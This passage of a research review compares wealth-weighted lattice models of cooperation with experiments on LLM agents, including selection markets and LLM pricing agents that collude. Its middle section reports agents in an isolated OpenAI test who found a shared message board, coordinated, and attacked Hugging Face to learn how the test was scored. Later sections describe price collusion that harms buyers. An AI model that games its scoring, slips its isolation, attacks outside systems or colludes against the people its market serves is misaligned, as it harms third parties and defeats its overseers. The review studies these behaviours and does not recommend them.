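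*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. This time GPT-5.4 Mini translated all strategies into code, so differences in coding ability couldn't affect the comparison. The cooperative attitude won most often in only 6 of 12 cases, but in 9 when a different model did the translation. In runs with an equal start and no errors, aggression never won more than 23% of the time. With the standard prompt, its share ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

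These experiments don't show whether newer models would do better in the donor game. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in the first follow-up, while GPT-4o had done worst in the donor game. The change of game could explain this difference, because partners in the prisoner's dilemma met 1,000 times and could respond to each other's moves, while donors had to rely on how strangers had treated others.

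### When users copy one another

The prisoner's dilemma results come from two-player games. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection in larger groups and found much less cooperation. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Users told their assistants to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models wrote their strategies in advance as code.

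After each generation of games, every user compared payoffs with one other user, chosen at random from the whole population, and copied that user's model and instruction with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Small random changes kept all options available. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

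| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective-risk game | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated in large groups even though users copied success much as players do on a lattice. Willis and colleagues think small groups helped because some, by chance, contained only collective users, who then earned a lot. If half the users are collective, 1 in 16 groups of four consists entirely of them, but practically no group of 64 does (own calculation). All-collective groups resemble clusters of cooperators on a lattice, except that they break up after the game.

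Group size also changed the return on contributing. With r = 2, a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64 (own calculation). The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of meeting other cooperators from the smaller net loss from contributing in small groups. Wealth didn't accumulate across generations, so cooperative users couldn't build up a lead that raised their later stakes.

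### Selection by bankruptcy

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026), wealth directly determined which agents survived. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Over 25 rounds, the agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers.

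Every agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500. In the other, errors carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. If an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewrite of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't adapt on purpose.

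In a third condition, which had no payments or bankruptcies, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

| Measure | Errors fined | Tokens charged | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
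| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original family lines left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. When errors cost 500 units, an agent breaks even if it answers 80% of problems correctly. An agent with the initial average accuracy, 37%, loses about 215 units per round and goes bankrupt after about five rounds. When tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. An agent that uses 309 tokens per answer also goes bankrupt after about five rounds (own calculation).

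Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though agents weren't paid to give wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Across all agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Prompts that told an agent to work without showing any steps survived because they saved money, and inaccuracy spread with them. In 8 of 10 runs, the whole final population descended from a single original agent.

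Accumulated wealth therefore selects for whatever the payment rule rewards, along with any traits linked to it. The agents in this market never interacted, so the experiment didn't measure cooperation. But if helping another agent uses tokens and earns nothing, a charge per token could select against helpfulness too, even if nobody intended it.

### Separating selection from rewriting

In the condition without selection, where only rewriting could change behaviour, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors. The 29-point rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that rewriting tends to produce more elaborate prompts. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market that fined errors than without selection, and significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens, so selection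 had an effect in both markets. Selection may not explain the higher token use in the market that fined errors, because the difference from the condition without selection wasn't significant.

The donor game had no such control. Its new agents rewrote the survivors' strategies, and Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Donations among Claude agents may therefore have risen partly because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it revises them.

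Selection probably also contributed. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors had given more than the eliminated agents, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen survivors would show how much donations change without selection. Scores would also have to be hidden from new agents, who could otherwise still favour the advice of high earners.

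The follow-ups with the prisoner's dilemma avoid this problem because the strategies stay fixed while selection acts on them. If payoffs had no effect, each attitude would take over in a share of runs about equal to its starting share. In the first follow-up, aggression started at 33% but took over in only 2% of runs for three of the four models, which is clear evidence of selection against it.

### How the experiments differ from the lattice

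The donor game and the arithmetic market share some features with the wealth-weighted lattice, but they treat wealth, copying and newcomers differently.

| Feature | Wealth-weighted lattice | Donor game | Arithmetic market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth when a strategy changes hands | Stays with the site | Returns to 10 for everyone | Belongs to the agent and disappears with it |
| Source of a new strategy | A neighbour | All six survivors | One of the five most profitable agents |
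| Newcomers' funds | No newcomers; all sites start equal | Same as survivors | 1,000 units, while survivors keep their balances |
| Effect of wealth | Sets the stakes | Limits gifts and decides survival | Decides survival |

In the models of Lee and colleagues and of Chadefaux and Helbing, wealth stays with the site, so a new defector can start out rich. It would start poor if wealth belonged to the agent instead.

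This difference could be large. On the ring at c = 0.8, with β = 100 and ε = 0.01, cooperators lose when wealth stays with the site. If a site's wealth instead returned to 1 whenever its strategy changed, cooperators inside a block would still grow 1.6% richer per step. After about 120 steps they would be seven times as rich as the newcomers, enough to advance even across sites that had just switched. At its initial speed, the boundary would retreat by about 36 sites at each end in that time, which a large block could survive. This rough estimate (own calculation) leaves out gains and losses between cooperators and defectors, and nobody has simulated this version.

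Such a result would still require local copying. In the arithmetic market, a profitable prompt can replace any bankrupt agent's prompt in the next round, so a block of cooperators would have no protected interior. If partners are also random and their reputations are unknown, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of players. Defectors avoid the cost of cooperating in every game and grow richer, so wealth-weighted stakes would strengthen defection. Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing groups whose members mostly interact with one another, which could give cooperators some of the protection that neighbours provide on a lattice.

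In the market, by contrast, newcomers' funds matter because they determine how many wrong answers an agent can survive. If errors carry a fine, a new agent goes bankrupt after three wrong answers in a row. One that has answered correctly for ten rounds has 2,000 units and can survive five in a row (own calculation). Past success gives it more time before bankruptcy, as in Chen and Szolnoki's model of paid entry, but doesn't increase the payoff from its next answer. In the donor game, past success can increase later gifts, but only until the generation ends. Generous agents pass on their strategies but not their wealth, so they can't build the lasting lead that reverses the boundary's movement on the ring.

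## Where does the comparison with deployed multi-agent systems fail?

The ring model makes a prediction about AI agents if each agent deals with the same few partners for a long time, the weaker partner's resources limit the stakes, agents keep their gains, and successful policies spread only between neighbours. A large enough group of cooperating agents should then lose ground to exploiters at first, grow rich by dealing with one another, and finally outgrow the exploiters. With the noise and stake size that Lee and colleagues mostly used, this should happen at any cost-benefit ratio below about 0.7.

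Agent systems from 2025 and 2026 rarely meet all four conditions, and they break three other assumptions of the model. Nobody has tested how each of these differences would change the result, so the last column of the table is inference.

| The model assumes | In many agent systems | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Players have fixed neighbours | Agents can reach distant partners | Cooperators lose protection |
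| Strategies spread locally | One message or update can reach everyone | Behaviour changes faster and less predictably |
| Players keep their gains | Owners set, refill and withdraw budgets | Wealth gaps stay small |
| The poorer party limits the stakes | Attackers can take more than they risk | Rich cooperators become targets |
| Everyone has the same two actions | Stronger models can do things weaker ones can't | Could go either way |
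| Only clusters protect cooperators | Contracts, identity and reputation can too | More cooperation than predicted |
| Only the players' payoffs matter | Cooperation can harm outsiders | Same outcome, but it may be a bad one |

### Distant partners and shared information

In the market that Anthropic ran for its employees, any agent could trade with any other. The 69 agents made 186 deals in the version that led to real exchanges, so the average agent took part in five or six. At least 92% of the 2,346 possible pairs never traded (own calculation). But on the ring at c = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, cooperators need about seven steps at the boundary to build a sufficient lead, which means about 28 games with each partner.

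Agents meant to work alone may still find one another. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

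About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Once one agent found a way in, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% within the same day. On a ring of 1,200 players, a strategy that starts with one player and spreads to one more player per step in each direction would need about 600 steps to reach everyone (own calculation).

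Fast communication can favour defectors, though it doesn't always. Suppose partners stay fixed, but owners can copy the highest earner anywhere on the ring. At c = 0.6 and equal wealth, leaving out ε, a cooperator between two cooperators earns 0.8 and a defector at the edge of a block of cooperators earns 1, so defection would spread everywhere at once, even to the middle of the block.

If owners instead copied only neighbours for the first seven steps or so, cooperators in the interior would become rich enough to earn more than that defector. Cooperation would then spread everywhere once wider copying began (own calculation). The result depends on who is ahead when information becomes public, and cooperators need an initial period of local copying to get ahead.

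### Copies of the same model

Unlike players on a lattice, agents that run on the same model can start behaving alike without copying each other. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agent that founded the main message board didn't know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Later, two agents introduced personal mailboxes on the main board about five hours apart, and METR believes that the second did not take the idea from the first. Agents also understood very short messages from one another, perhaps because they shared so much context.

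Suppose each member of a group of five cooperates with probability 1/2. If the members decide independently, all five cooperate in 1 of 32 cases. If they always decide alike because they run on the same model, all five cooperate in half the cases and defect in the other half (own calculation). Large cooperative groups can thus form without accumulated wealth, but a single update or persuasive message can also make all their members defect.

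When all the agents run on the same model, there may be no boundary between cooperators and defectors where rich cooperators could stop defection from spreading. Selection also has little effect if every agent behaves alike. An owner who replaces the model changes the whole population at once, regardless of which agents had earned more.

The incident is weak evidence about how often agents coordinate in ordinary use. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed agents to look for help and ways to cheat. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Agents with solvable tasks and no such training might have ignored the board.

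### Budgets that owners control

The ring mechanism works only if cooperators keep what they earn and can stake it later. In Anthropic's market, the company settled each agent's balance with the employee after the experiment, so agents had no later rounds in which to invest their profits.

OpenAI's agents started with unequal budgets. The agent that founded the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task but a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed the work of hundreds of agents. Its budget helped it lead, but that budget came from the owner rather than from earlier success.

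Owners can also end cooperation at any moment. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. OpenAI later deactivated the research model.

Some changes to agents' budgets do not weaken the wealth mechanism. In the table, a cooperator with 100 units and a defector with 50 occupy neighbouring sites at the boundary. At c = 0.7, cooperators tend to advance if the ratio of cooperator to defector wealth is above 1.67, assuming the ratio is the same one site further back (own calculation).

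| What the owner does | Balances afterwards | Wealth ratio | Cooperators tend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 and 50 | 2.0 | Advance |
| Takes 10% from everyone | 90 and 45 | 2.0 | Advance |
| Gives everyone 50 units | 150 and 100 | 1.5 | Retreat |
| Resets everyone to 100 units | 100 and 100 | 1.0 | Retreat |

A loss that takes the same percentage from everyone leaves the ratio of their wealth unchanged. In the contest model of de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, payoffs don't grow with wealth, so with a 10% loss per round, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours can never accumulate more than 36 units. When stakes grow with wealth, as they do on the ring, wealth has no such ceiling as long as gains exceed losses.

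Equal grants shrink the ratio without making anyone poorer. An owner who regularly tops up every agent's computing budget could therefore unintentionally stop cooperators from gaining an advantage. Fixed running costs could have the opposite effect if exploiters run out of money first, as they did at moderate entry fees in Chen and Szolnoki's model.

### Attackers who risk little

The poorer-party rule protects rich cooperators from poor defectors, but no such rule limits an attacker's gain. In a UK AI Security Institute test with safeguards off and no active defenders, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in to a simulated company network cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A company's potential loss in a real attack depends on what it owns, not on the attacker's budget.

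Suppose that in the ring, the poorer partner's wealth still limits the stakes between two cooperators, but the cooperator's wealth sets the stakes when a defector exploits a cooperator. The same calculation as before then gives a threshold of c/(2 − 3c) instead of 1/(2(1 − c)). The table compares the two thresholds (own calculation).

| Cost-benefit ratio c | Threshold if the poorer party always limits the stakes | Threshold if the victim's wealth limits exploitation |
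|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.65 | 1.43 | 13.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.67 | None |

Once c reaches 2/3, no lead in wealth is large enough to sustain cooperation. A richer cooperator at the boundary also loses more, as happens when a player's own wealth sets the stakes.

The model therefore probably overstates how well wealth protects cooperators who can be robbed. The error would be smaller if rich agents spent part of their wealth on security. Wealth would then protect them by making attacks harder, which is not how it protects cooperators on the ring.

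### Capability is more than a multiplier

Wealth in the lattice model multiplies a player's payoffs but leaves it with the same two actions, whereas greater capability can give an AI agent new actions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Higher stakes would not have enabled GPT-5.6 Sol to break in.

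As agents become more capable, they can gain actions that a model with only cooperation and defection can't represent. Growing capability could raise or lower cooperation, because an agent that can detect fraud is harder to exploit, while one that can forge records is better at exploiting others.

More capable agents can also get better terms in an honest trade. In Anthropic's experiment, the average price was $18.63 when both sides used Claude Opus 4.5, but $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a buyer using the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Equal budgets may not remove such an advantage. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that more capable agents may still bid more effectively or get more out of the same resources.

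The employees barely noticed the difference. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time (own calculation).

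Owners can't reliably copy success they don't notice, so selection among their agents would resemble very noisy copying in the lattice models. That noise could help or harm cooperators, depending on how agents are connected. Firms that compare their agents' accounts would probably copy success more reliably than these employees.

### Contracts, identity and reputation

A lattice player can't punish a defector, refuse to deal with one or sign a contract, so cooperators need to be near one another. Agents with better ways to enforce agreements may cooperate without clustering.

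Suppose each partner in a donation game pays a deposit d and loses it if the other can prove that it defected. If proof succeeds with probability q, cooperating is more profitable than defecting when q × d > c, where c is the cost of cooperating. At c = 0.6 and d = 1, defection is unprofitable if the chance of proof is above 60%, even between equally rich strangers who meet once. But if wealth raises the stakes tenfold, defecting saves 6 instead of 0.6, and a deposit of 1 no longer deters anyone (own calculation). In a market with growing stakes, deposits would have to grow as well.

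Payments can also change what counts as cooperation. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes two assistants that want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way and the other pays it for the concession, so the agent that gives way doesn't need a rich neighbourhood to end up better off.

Reputation requires agents to know whom they are dealing with. On the message board that METR studied, agents had names, but any agent could post under another's name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without appearing to check the signature.

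The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file. The owner thanked it on returning. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan. A few agents also traded favours by watching over each other's work in case one crashed.

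All this suggests that the ring model underestimates how much agents can cooperate when they can talk and identify one another. These abilities also make the wealth effect harder to detect. If rich agents in a real market cooperate more, contracts or reputations may explain both their cooperation and their wealth.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The lattice models measure success by how many players cooperate and leave out anyone outside the game. Suppose each cooperative act on the ring also reduces an outsider's payoff by h. This loss doesn't affect the players' payoffs, so cooperators still win under the same conditions. But each act does more harm than good once h exceeds 1 − c, which is 0.4 when c is 0.6 (own calculation).

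The attack on Hugging Face fits this description. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others useful information, which made them cooperators in the model's terms. Certain agents acted as recruiters and looked for participants with little budget left. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, treats collusion as a type of failure alongside conflict and miscoordination.

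Price collusion is the best-studied example. Sellers cooperate with one another by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting the others. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment by Fish and colleagues, who found that language-model agents could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026) used a similar market with four sellers. The agents couldn't communicate and were prompted only to maximise their firm's long-run profit. Each seller earns 0.08 per period if all four charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if they all charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

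The sellers therefore face a social dilemma in which cooperation more than doubles each seller's profit, but that cooperation harms buyers. Moving from the competitive price to the joint-profit price raises the four sellers' combined profit by 0.48 but lowers consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain from a market, by 0.66 (own calculation).

In markets where all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek Flash 24%. Sellers running on GPT-5 Nano captured none of it because their prices drifted above the level that maximises joint profit, which lost them too many customers.

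*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what weakens collusion among AI agents, most of which used the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, while "short-sighted" ones prioritised immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
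| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information greatly weakened collusion, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one followed. In Jun Yeong Lee's experiment, mixing models from different companies did not reduce collusion on average. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Using several suppliers is therefore not a reliable safeguard against collusion.

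The mixed markets also cast doubt on the idea that the most cooperative agents grow richest. Gemini started and settled at the highest prices, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when they shared a market, because they charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. If owners copied the policies that earned most, they would copy the agents that undercut Gemini, and Gemini's policy of keeping prices high might disappear.

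Collusion between fixed rivals also occurs outside the laboratory. Jun Yeong Lee cites a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software was not based on language models, but the result suggests that the long-term, local relationships that help cooperators on a lattice can also help sellers at their customers' expense.

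External enforcement can limit such cooperation, but the evidence on simple instructions is mixed. In markets with two sellers, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that external enforcement reduced collusion, while a ban written into the prompt did not. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. The two studies used different markets and models, so a ban may work only for some agents.

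### A test in the most suitable setting

The ring model fits best where agents trade with the same few partners for months, keep their earnings and limit each order to what the smaller partner can afford to lose. Purchasing agents for firms in a supply chain could meet these conditions. *Virtual Agent Economies* also describes robots that pay one another for help. They too might deal mostly with neighbours, because each can be in only one place at a time.

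An experiment could place 200 trading agents on a ring and give 100 adjacent ones a cooperative policy. In each round, every agent plays a donation game with c = 0.6 by filling an order for each of its two partners. Good work costs the supplier 0.6 per unit of stake and is worth 1 to the partner, while poor work costs nothing and is worth nothing.

Each order would be 4% of the poorer partner's balance. In the model of Lee and colleagues, each pair plays four games per step at 1%, so a single game at 4% gives a cooperator among equally rich cooperators the same 3.2% growth per round. After each round, owners would take turns replacing their agent's policy with one of its two neighbours' policies, using the model's copying rule. Setting β to 25 instead of 100 would keep the noise the same.

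The rough estimate used earlier for blocks on the ring suggests that the boundary should take on the order of 90 rounds to build up a sufficient lead, and would typically stray about nine sites in that time. A block of 100 should therefore be large enough to shrink and then recover. A run of 300 rounds would need 60,000 decisions, about a third as many as in Jun Yeong Lee's pricing experiment (own calculation).

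The experimenter could then break one assumption at a time. The table gives the predictions (own calculation).

| Change to the market | Prediction at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| None | Cooperators lose ground, then recover once the wealth ratio at the boundary passes 1.25 |
| All orders have the same fixed size | Cooperators keep losing ground |
| Owners equalise balances every five rounds | The wealth ratio never exceeds about 1.17, so cooperators keep losing ground |
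| Owners copy the highest earner anywhere from the start | Defection spreads through the whole market almost at once |
| The cooperator's balance sets the stakes when its partner defects | Cooperators need a wealth ratio of 3, so they recover later or not at all |

These predictions assume that agents follow their policies. The experimenter would have to check how often a cooperative agent delivers poor work, especially after a partner has done so. If agents often abandon their policies, a failed prediction would be weak evidence about the effect of wealth.

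The timing of a recovery would be more informative than the final number of cooperators. Contracts, reputation or a cooperative model could also produce a market full of cooperators, but there is no reason to expect them to start the recovery at a wealth ratio of about 1.25. Repeating the experiment at c = 0.65 would further test this, because the recovery should then begin at a ratio of about 1.43.

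A second version could add buyers outside the ring who pay more whenever two agents cooperate. If the agents don't know about these buyers, the model predicts the same recovery as before, however much the buyers lose. If the agents know about the buyers and cooperate less as a result, their concern for outsiders would be limiting harmful cooperation, an effect the model leaves out.
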